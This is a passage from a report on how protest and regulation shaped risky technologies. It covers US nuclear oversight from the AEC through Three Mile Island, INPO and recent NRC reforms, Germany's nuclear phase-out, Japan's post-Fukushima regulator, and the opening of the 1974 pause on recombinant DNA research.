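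The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned to study emergency cooling with an experimental reactor in Idaho, but it diverted money from this work to its breeder reactor programme. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary experiments on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

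The results cast doubt on the calculations the AEC relied on, though they did not prove that the system would fail in a real plant, where the core was 144 inches long and the water followed different channels. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it published interim rules for emergency cooling.

The news came out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, formed in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, attacked the rules as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC agreed to public hearings, which began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The final rule made only small changes to the interim one, though Walker considers them important. The hearings had a larger effect on the AEC's reputation, because newspapers repeatedly put hostile testimony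 about its safety work on their front pages.

### Warm rivers, radiation limits and Calvert Cliffs

Nuclear plants also returned water to rivers and lakes 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than they took it in, which could harm fish. The AEC said it had no legal power over hazards other than radiation, and the courts agreed. Utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers or ponds, then found that lawsuits, delays and bad publicity cost them more. By 1971 most new plants on inland waterways included cooling equipment, a change that opponents had brought about with little help from the regulator.

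The AEC's response on radiation was less substantial. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, calculated that exposing the whole population to the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancer cases a year. Most specialists thought this estimate greatly exaggerated the risk, but in June 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Many plants would still have had to change very little, because in 1968 most had released less than 3 percent of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases.

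The AEC suffered its worst defeat in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental impact of their actions. The AEC decided to rely on other agencies' assessments, and to discuss environmental issues at licence hearings only if a party raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act".

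James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman that summer, chose not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their political battles, and said its role was to be a "referee serving the public interest".

### Why Congress split the agency

One critic compared the AEC's double role of developing and regulating nuclear energy to letting a fox guard a henhouse. By 1974 many supporters of nuclear power also wanted a separate regulator, according to the NRC's *History*. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon had asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, presumably to speed up licensing. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and a body that later became part of the Department of Energy took over development.

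The two sides therefore supported the same reform for nearly opposite reasons. The oil crisis might have led Congress to reorganise energy research even without protests against reactors. The backlash probably mattered more in giving the safety staff their own commission, since public distrust of the AEC had also become a problem for companies that wanted to build plants.

After the split, officials whose job was to develop reactors could no longer overrule the safety staff. But the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory work and many unsolved safety problems. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a lit candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. Nader reports in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that a specialist at the NRC and three engineers at General Electric resigned early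 the next year over dangers they considered unresolved.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* explains that the operators blamed the loss on a leak they already knew about. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators reduced its flow to a trickle. By the time they understood the problem and flooded the core, about half of it had melted.

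The containment building held. By one estimate, the reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131, and 14 or 15 curies escaped. The emergency cooling system that had caused so much argument also worked once the operators let it run. Regulators had concentrated on the danger of a large pipe breaking and paid much less attention to small faults that people could make worse. Similar malfunctions had already occurred elsewhere, including one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but the NRC had no system for studying reports of them and passing on the lessons.

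The accident frightened people far more than its physical effects would suggest. Officials gave contradictory accounts of the danger for days, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier. Before the accident, about 60 percent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, roughly 45 percent supported it and 45 percent opposed it. Walker notes that most people still did not want to close existing plants.

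President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study for a later federal commission, quotes its main findings. The Kemeny Commission said that the industry "must dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations". It wanted strict government standards but warned that a company could meet all of them and still run an unsafe plant, so it said the industry also had to set and police its own standards. The commission recommended replacing the NRC with an agency under a single administrator, but Carter kept the five commissioners and gave their chairman more power.

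The NRC's reforms dealt fairly directly with what had gone wrong. It tightened the training and testing of operators, set rules on their shifts and overtime, and promoted the use of simulators. It expanded its resident inspector programme to place at least two inspectors at every site. A new office began to analyse reports from operating plants, so that a problem at one plant, such as a valve failure, might serve as a warning to others.

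Another reform gave states a way to block new plants, which the NRC had not expected. After the confusion around Three Mile Island, the NRC required every plant to have a plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles, and it assumed that state and local officials would help write one. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually accepted concessions from the state in return for agreeing never to operate it. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across its border in New Hampshire. The NRC responded in 1988 by letting utilities write the plans themselves, and it then licensed Seabrook.

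### How the industry inspects itself

Before the end of 1979, the power companies had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for industry self-regulation, in which firms set safety rules and enforce them on one another. The best-known account, by Rees, is titled *Hostages of Each Other* (1995) because a serious accident at the worst-run plant in the country could ruin the owners of the best one. Stoneturn Consultants report Rees's finding that the companies also hoped to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC, so public anger influenced them partly through fear of government action.

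INPO sends a team to each plant about once every two years. The team, which includes INPO staff and people on loan from other power companies, examines the plant and how the company's managers support it. In 2010 INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, testified that INPO had carried out nearly 1,200 of these evaluations since 1980. More than 13,000 people from the industry had served on the teams, and they took ideas back to their own plants.

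INPO then briefs the company's chief executive in person, with the managers responsible for the plant in the room. Some companies ignored the findings in the early years. After a review by senior industry executives, led by Lee Sillin, INPO used tougher language in its reports and started giving each plant a numerical rating. It discusses the ratings at an annual meeting of chief executives from all the companies. Stoneturn Consultants, summarising Rees, call this "management by embarrassment".

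A bad rating can also cost money. After Three Mile Island, all nuclear plants had to carry insurance from a company the industry owns collectively. The company covers only INPO members and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Boiler insurers had used similar pressure a century earlier, but their cover was optional.

If a plant still does not improve, INPO can go over its managers' heads to the chief executive and then to the board of directors. Rees describes how INPO did this at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where its pressure helped to force out the managers. The NRC had already ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, so the company faced more than peer pressure. It might have resisted INPO for longer if its reactors had still been earning money.

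The public does not see the evaluations. INPO at first sent them to every company in the industry, but it later restricted each report to the company concerned because it thought people would then speak more openly. The industry rejected only one of the Sillin review's recommendations, which was to name the best and worst plants in public. Ralph Nader fought for access to the reports for nine years and lost in 1993. NRC staff can read them at the plants. Rees got around the secrecy through the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs several reactors and, as a federal agency, has to release documents on request.

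Secrecy may well help INPO's inspectors get honest answers. It also means outsiders cannot check whether a plant's rating matches its condition, or whether INPO is lenient with a powerful member.

### Did the plants become safer?

Ellis told the 2010 inquiry that the typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by the 2000s. An automatic shutdown means that something has gone wrong, and the crew must keep the core cool while they deal with it. Ellis also reported that workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level, and that plants produced more than 91 percent of the electricity they could have generated by running continuously at full power, up from 63 percent. The output figure measures reliability more than safety, since a company can also raise output by putting off repairs.

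Meltdowns worried the public most, but they are too rare for yearly statistics to show much about whether the risk changed. By Ellis's count, American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) before Three Mile Island. They have since run for more than 4,000 without another meltdown. If the risk had never changed, the chance of a single accident falling so early in the record would be only about one in ten. This is weak evidence that the risk fell, because it rests on one accident.

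The cause of the improvement is less clear. The presidential commission on the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill considered INPO central to the industry's transformation. But the commission drew on Ellis's testimony and cited Rees's book extensively, so its conclusion is not entirely independent of theirs. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC's reforms also began at about the same time.

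The plants were also getting older, which reduces risk at first. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes the risk over a reactor's life as a bathtub-shaped curve, high in the break-in phase and again when parts wear out. Many American reactors were new around 1980, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway as crews found the early faults.

Changes in ownership contributed too. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. These changes came too late to explain the gains of the 1980s, but they are a reason not to credit INPO with all of the later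 rise in output.

INPO probably deserves a good deal of credit for the early gains in training and information sharing, because its programmes addressed weaknesses in both that Three Mile Island had exposed. No one knows how much of the improvement the NRC would have achieved alone.

### The case that the regulator stayed weak

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC had given the owner several extra weeks before it had to shut the reactor down for inspection. The NRC, the owner and Congress's auditors later concluded that the near-disaster would not have happened if the owner and the NRC had followed their own procedures.

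At a Senate hearing in 2004, George Voinovich of Ohio asked the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, why the agency had no rule on safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that determine whether people take safety seriously. Diaz replied that such a rule would involve the NRC in managing the plants. Voinovich pointed out that the NRC was already judging the safety culture at Davis-Besse, a plant it had kept closed for about two years. The NRC had the power to act against a bad plant, but it had been slow to notice the problems at Davis-Besse.

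iWatch News' *Nuclear miscalculation* criticised the NRC for protecting plants only against events it considered likely, and not against freak earthquakes or storms. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted ten "near misses" at American plants in 2015, as The New Atlantis reports, including problems that might have made a meltdown ten times as likely. These are serious criticisms, though a count of near misses also depends on inspectors finding and reporting them. A regulator that looked less carefully might have had a lower total.

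### The case that rules and protest priced reactors out

After 1978 American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. In *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It*, Penney (2022) puts much of the blame on an NRC rule, in effect from 1975, that plants must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Penney, an advocate of nuclear power, argues that designers can never fully meet this standard and so must keep adding expensive safety features. He also cites an estimate that by 1978 the government was imposing 1.3 new requirements every working day.

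That estimate is from before Three Mile Island, so the growth in rules began before the accident. But the number of requirements does not measure their cost. Limits on routine releases were probably not the most expensive requirements, since most plants had already been releasing far less than the old limits allowed. Changes to the design of a half-built plant probably cost more, because builders sometimes had to redo finished work.

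Meanwhile, demand for electricity was falling short of the utilities' plans. Penney reports that electricity use grew by 7.3 percent a year from 1960 to 1973 but by only 2.2 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. Utilities cancelled eighty nuclear plants between 1974 and 1978. Ellis told the 2010 inquiry that companies cancelled nearly 100 after Three Mile Island, but the collapse was already under way before the accident.

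High interest rates made every delay more expensive, because a utility pays interest on an unfinished plant that is earning nothing. At 12 percent, a two-year delay adds interest equal to about a quarter of the money already spent. A new rule that held up construction for two years would have cost a utility much less in the early 1960s, when interest rates were low, so it is difficult to separate the effect of regulation from that of interest rates.

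The early prices were also misleading. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, knowing that it would probably lose money. It and its rival Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts before they stopped offering them. Some of the later increase in price came from buyers starting to pay what reactors had cost to build all along. Companies had also gone straight to very large designs without building prototypes, and then had to fix the problems that followed.

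In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined five decades of American data and found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulations. Regulation may also account for some of the soft costs, because a builder who has to document and inspect more work needs more supervisors.

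The Vogtle plant in Georgia shows that nuclear projects can go badly wrong for other reasons. Its builders used a newer one-step licensing process, which the NRC had designed to settle safety questions before construction. By 2022 the project was five years late and nearly $16 billion over budget, according to Penney, and Westinghouse, the designer of its reactors, had gone through bankruptcy.

Slower growth in electricity demand probably ended more projects than protest did, while regulation and poor management made the surviving ones much more expensive. Opponents blocked some plants, such as Shoreham, but this did not necessarily make people safer. Where utilities burned coal instead, they produced air pollution that kills people every year, whereas the Three Mile Island accident caused no known deaths.

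### New pressure on the regulator

Wellock and Boyle record that the NRC survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. More recently, Congress has challenged how the NRC works. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, it told the agency to revise its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025, when he issued an executive order on reforming the NRC. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the agency to reconsider the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The next month, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

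The NRC (2014) had earlier said that separating the regulator from the promoter made American oversight credible. A regulator told to encourage the industry and to meet deadlines for its decisions faces some of the same pressure that the AEC did in 1956. The order does not recreate the AEC, however, because the Department of Energy still runs the government's own reactor programmes.

*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, July 2026) reported on a 553-page proposal that might be the most consequential change to licensing in a generation. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, September 2026) described proposed changes to licensing and oversight that would apply to both existing and new plants. The NRC said it wanted to remove outdated requirements and concentrate on the larger risks.

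The first major reactor rule to become final under the order was narrower. It lets companies support an application with test data from demonstration reactors run by the energy and war departments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. If the NRC's staff check those differences properly, the rule could save time without weakening protection.

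The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* opposes the wider programme. It argues that the government risks catastrophe by speeding up nuclear development to supply AI data centres, when reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop. The danger depends on which requirements the NRC finally removes, and the largest proposals cover so many that it is too early to judge them as a whole.

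In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had doubted the Detroit breeder and pressed the AEC to study meltdowns. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other significant safety issues. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. The investment writer Gayed says in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026) that the change ends mandatory committee review of 85 licence renewals, and that the public can comment until 17 December.

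Under the new rule, the committee would presumably still have examined the Detroit breeder because its design was novel. It is less likely to examine a familiar reactor that is wearing out, although the corrosion at Davis-Besse was in a plant that had been running for more than twenty years.

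## Nuclear power in Germany and Japan: closing the plants or rebuilding the regulator

Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, almost 50 years after protesters occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl, a village near the French border. The German government had set the final timetable after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Japan, where the disaster happened, created a new regulator instead and has been restarting reactors under stricter rules.

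### From Wyhl to the first phase-out law

Farmers and winegrowers led the opposition at Wyhl. Onusseit reports that critics warned about changes to the climate and falling groundwater as well as safety. Protesters occupied the site in February 1975, just after construction began. Police removed them, but a much larger crowd soon retook the site and held it for months. In 1977 an administrative court in Freiburg cancelled the construction permit because the design lacked protection against a burst reactor vessel. A higher court later overturned that ruling, but the state government gave up on the project anyway.

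The Greens became a national party in 1980 and entered the federal parliament, the Bundestag, in 1983. The anti-nuclear movement's next big target was a plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria for reprocessing used nuclear fuel. About 80,000 people demonstrated against it less than a month before a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986.

The federal government still supported nuclear power, but within weeks of Chernobyl it created an environment ministry and put it in charge of reactor safety. That autumn the Social Democrats, the main opposition party, called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. They did not win a federal election until 1998, when they formed a government with the Greens.

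The new government negotiated a phase-out with the power companies in 2000, and it became law in 2002. The law banned new plants and limited how much more electricity each existing reactor could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. The last reactors would have closed in the early 2020s.

### The reversal and the final decision

In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of twelve years. The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, and within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months. Later that month the Greens doubled their share of the vote in Baden-Württemberg, the state where Wyhl is, and went on to lead the state government.

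On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag voted to keep eight reactors shut and close the other nine by the end of 2022. The government's reactor safety commission had found German plants better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures, so the vote was not based on new evidence that they were unsafe. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies, the government let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023.

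Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, spent a few hours researching each of several cases and guessed that protest raised the probability of Germany's phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. That may be too low. Most countries with reactors kept them after Fukushima, but Germany already had a phase-out law to return to, largely because of a party that grew out of the protests.

### Why the same protest failed in France

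France's anti-nuclear movement was at first stronger than Germany's. Its members took part in the Wyhl occupation, and in the late 1970s it was the most active in Europe. But France still carried out almost all of its nuclear programme. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* attributes this to the lack of any way for protesters to influence policy through the courts, the parties or local government.

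The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt developed this kind of explanation in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States. He asked how open each political system was to new demands and how capable the state was of carrying out its decisions. In his account, the French state was closed to new demands and strong at carrying out its decisions, because parliament had little control over energy policy and a state-owned company built the reactors.

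West Germany's political system was also fairly closed to protesters, but its federal government had less power to carry out its nuclear plans. State governments licensed the plants, and administrative courts could stop construction, as they did at Wyhl. Protesters could therefore delay the federal government's plans even when they could not persuade it to change them. The voting system also helped them, because a party with five percent of the vote won seats in the Bundestag, whereas French elections made it hard for a small party to win any.

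Kitschelt's theory explains why the anti-nuclear movement faced difficulty in France, but not why it collapsed, since French institutions had been much the same at its height. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), give more weight to the movement's allies. The French Socialists had supported the movement in opposition, but after winning power in 1981 they continued the nuclear programme almost unaltered, and the movement collapsed.

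Reactions to Chernobyl differed across western Europe, although in the first weeks nobody could say reliably which parts the fallout had hit hardest. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the protests reported in one national newspaper per country and found a surge in Germany, small increases in France and Switzerland, and no change in the Netherlands. Official advice also differed. At Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, the authorities told children not to play on the grass, and people stopped eating lettuce. Across the bridge in Strasbourg, officials said that very similar lettuce was harmless.

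The German federal government also said there was no acute danger, but state and local authorities closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables. In France, no major party or public body challenged the official claim that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border.

Koopmans and Duyvendak also doubted that public opinion explained which movements won. They compared polls with what happened to each country's nuclear plans. In the table, the anti-nuclear lead is the percentage of people who thought the risks unacceptable minus the percentage who thought nuclear power worthwhile.

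| | Anti-nuclear lead, 1978 | Anti-nuclear lead, 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share, 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 50% | 66% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 47% | 34% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 43% | 19% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23% | 0% |

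In 1978 the French were slightly more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes and much more hostile than the Italians, yet France built its reactors and the other two countries ended up with none. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that the success or failure of the opposition shaped public opinion. People who could not stop the reactors came to accept them, while people who saw a programme stall took this as proof that something was wrong with it.

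They apply the same reasoning to framing, the way campaigners define a problem. Movements across Europe used much the same slogans. The claim that nuclear power would lead to a police state began in France, where it convinced few people, but it became a major argument for the German movement.

Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, before the government decided to abandon its remaining plants, so public opinion helped cause that decision. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb studied 18 countries before Chernobyl and found that public opinion influenced nuclear programmes, as did political institutions, conflict among elites and how achievable a movement's goals were. French protesters had public support for a time, but they had no governing party or court to act on it.

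### Did closing the reactors make Germans safer?

Closing a reactor removes the risk that it will melt down, but something else has to supply the electricity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data on German power plants to estimate what replaced the lost nuclear power. They trained a machine learning model to predict how much each plant would produce, given demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. They then compared the actual electricity system with one in which the reactors that Germany closed after Fukushima had kept running.

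Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the electricity lost when Germany closed its reactors. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that this was still true in 2019, even after accounting for faster investment in renewables. The published study estimates that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

The best-known figure, about 1,100 extra deaths a year, comes from a 2019 working paper version of the study, which also gave a higher total cost, about $12 billion a year. The published range could be lower because of fewer estimated deaths, a lower value placed on each death, or both.

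Another study offers a rough check on the number of deaths. Liebig-Gonglach, Neunhäuserer and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Burden of Disease*, estimate that fine particles from all German coal plants caused the loss of 14,278 years of life in 2015, and nitrogen dioxide 19,443. Adding the two would count some deaths twice. If each death shortens a life by about ten years, the coal plants caused roughly 1,400 to 1,900 deaths that year, while generating about 270 terawatt-hours of electricity. The 2011 closures removed about 40 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing it all with average German coal power would cause only 200 to 300 deaths a year.

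This calculation leaves out deaths abroad and some diseases, but it suggests that 1,100 may be too high. Even 200 deaths a year are hard to justify by the accidents avoided. In a projection led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis, Chernobyl eventually causes about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe. For closure to prevent as many deaths as it caused, the eight reactors would otherwise have had to cause a disaster of that size every 80 years, roughly twenty times the worldwide rate per reactor up to 2011.

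Besides any deaths it causes, a nuclear accident can force people from their homes, as Fukushima did to about 150,000 people. It may be reasonable for a German to accept somewhat dirtier air to avoid any chance of losing a whole town. Nuclear waste is a weaker reason to close plants early. Early closure reduces new waste, but Germany still needs a permanent store for the waste its reactors had already produced.

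Defenders of the phase-out point to wind and solar power. Graichen and Hein (2021), in *10 years after Fukushima*, calculate that nuclear output fell by 76 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2020 while renewable output rose by 150. They also note that Germany exported more electricity after 2011. This doesn't contradict Jarvis and colleagues, because Germany would have exported even more with the reactors running.

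Graichen and Hein concede that coal use would have fallen sooner if the reactors had stayed open and renewables had grown just as fast, but they doubt that renewables would have done so. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* also argues that the phase-out substantially accelerated investment in renewables. The phase-out probably did help, but Germany had subsidised wind and solar power generously since 2000, and much of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

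The harm also shrank over time. In *Nuclear phase-out*, Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025) built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power that matched Germany's record before the phase-out. Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose above the synthetic Germany's for about six years, and the gap then narrowed until it disappeared in 2023. Germany might still have emitted less if it had kept its reactors, because the comparison is with a mix of other countries.

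Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) use a baseline of no shutdowns and calculate that fossil fuels would then have produced 26.6 percent of Germany's electricity in 2023 instead of 46.9 percent. The 2002 law would have closed most of the reactors by then anyway, so comparing the 2011 decision with that law would make the decision look much less harmful. It would also leave out the harm done by the 2002 law, the movement's main achievement.

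The campaign group WePlanet attributes more than 24,000 deaths to the whole nuclear exit and calls this six times the most pessimistic estimate for Chernobyl. That comparison is wrong because it implies a highest estimate of about 4,000 deaths, and the Cardis projection alone is about four times that.

The closures probably caused some deaths in the 2010s, most likely hundreds a year, because Germany phased out nuclear power before coal. It plans to stop using coal by 2038, according to Agora Energiewende's *What are Germany’s nuclear, coal and fossil gas phase-out strategies?*. Closing the dirtiest coal plants first would have saved more people. But the movement had spent decades campaigning against reactors, and in a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites, 81 percent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out.

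### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The United States had reduced the same conflict of interest in 1974. Officials rotated between jobs in the Japanese ministry, so few became experts in reactor safety, and those who regulated the industry might later have to promote it.

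The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The reactors shut down and the backup generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the generators. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted. In 2008, TEPCO staff had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible there. Managers asked for further study and did not build new defences.

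Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent inquiry, which called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". It found that the regulator and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could knock out all power there, and that the regulator had not required the company to act. Power companies had also lobbied successfully against stricter rules. A separate government-appointed inquiry found that neither TEPCO nor officials had prepared properly for a severe accident.

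The Diet's inquiry thought the earthquake might have damaged one reactor's cooling system before the tsunami arrived, while the government's inquiry found little sign of this. If the earthquake did cause such damage, higher sea walls alone would not have been enough.

### A regulator outside the ministry

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012, with five commissioners whom ministers cannot overrule on safety. It is attached to the environment ministry, and the law limits transfers of its staff back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The government had proposed a less independent agency, but the opposition parties insisted on a commission.

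Protest probably had less influence than the accident on Japan's decision to rebuild its regulator. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Tokyo that summer against the restart of two reactors at the Ohi plant, but the Diet had passed the law in June, before the largest demonstrations and two weeks before its own inquiry reported. Public distrust still mattered, because the government could not expect people to accept restarts approved by the old regulator.

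The new authority's rules took effect in July 2013 and apply to old plants as well as new ones. Companies must prepare for the largest tsunami they can expect at each site and keep important buildings off active faults. They also need a protected backup facility in case of a terrorist attack, and extra power supplies.

The authority has used its powers against several companies:

- In 2020 a reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down because its owner had missed the deadline for the backup facility.
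- In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from running its huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after security failures there. The ban lasted more than two years.
- In 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, because there might be an active fault underneath. This was its first outright rejection.
- In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data that understated the risk.

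Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima disaster and ran none between September 2013 and August 2015. Power companies had restarted 14 by the end of 2025 and have permanently closed more than 20. In January 2026 TEPCO started a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first since the disaster, but had to stop it within a day or so because of an alarm during the start-up. The authority's strictness explains only some of the long delays, since courts and local governments also caused some. Meanwhile, Japan burned more imported gas and coal, with some of the same harmful effects as in Germany.

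Reactors that meet the new rules are very probably safer than they were in 2010, since the rules deal directly with the failures at Fukushima. But the authority does not approve evacuation plans, which it leaves mainly to local governments, and this is a serious gap. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, while officials count more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture from the hardships of evacuation and displacement. In 2024 an earthquake on the Noto peninsula blocked roads that people near the Shika plant would have needed in an evacuation.

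The authority has also lost control over reactors' operating lives to the economy ministry, which promotes nuclear power. The law the authority enforces used to limit a reactor's life to 40 years, with one possible extension of 20 years. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit to a law run by the ministry and let companies exclude years when a reactor was shut down for safety reviews. The authority still has to inspect ageing reactors. One of its five commissioners voted against the change.

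### What the international bodies can compel

Chernobyl had already shown that one country's bad reactor could contaminate its neighbours. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Western countries had detected it, so in 1986 governments agreed on a treaty that requires them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

In 1989 the companies that run nuclear plants formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and TEPCO was a member long before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Much like the American industry's institute, the association sends teams from other companies to inspect each plant and keeps their reports confidential. It cannot fine a company or close a plant, and it has less leverage than the institute because not every country has a strict regulator or a shared insurer to back up its advice.

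The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, is legally binding but has no penalties. Every three years, each country reports on its own safety record and other countries question the report. The convention requires countries to effectively separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Japan joined in the 1990s, but its regulator stayed inside the economy ministry until after the Fukushima disaster. In 2013, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required countries to upgrade old reactors. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

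The European Union had more success with old Soviet-designed reactors because it could offer countries membership in return for closing the riskiest ones. Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania had to agree to close theirs in order to join, and the EU helped pay for the work. Lithuania shut down the second of its two Chernobyl-type reactors at the end of 2009.

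## Gene splicing in the laboratory: scientists' pause, a city's revolt and a review system

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off some of the most exciting experiments in their field. There had been no accident, and few people outside the laboratories had heard of the work. Unlike the nuclear industry, which had defended its reactors against outside critics, these biologists raised the alarm about their own technology. Two years later, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were picketing city hall over the research.

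The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut the DNA with enzymes, splice a piece into a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the new gene whenever it divides. They usually used *Escherichia coli* as the host because biologists knew it well, but *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. If a laboratory strain carried a toxin gene or part of a tumour virus, it might infect a worker and then spread outside the laboratory.

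The eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, wanted a pause on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The scientists also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. Laboratories appear to have respected the pause, probably partly because it lasted only about seven months and left most of the field free to continue.

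### Matching precautions to risk at Asilomar

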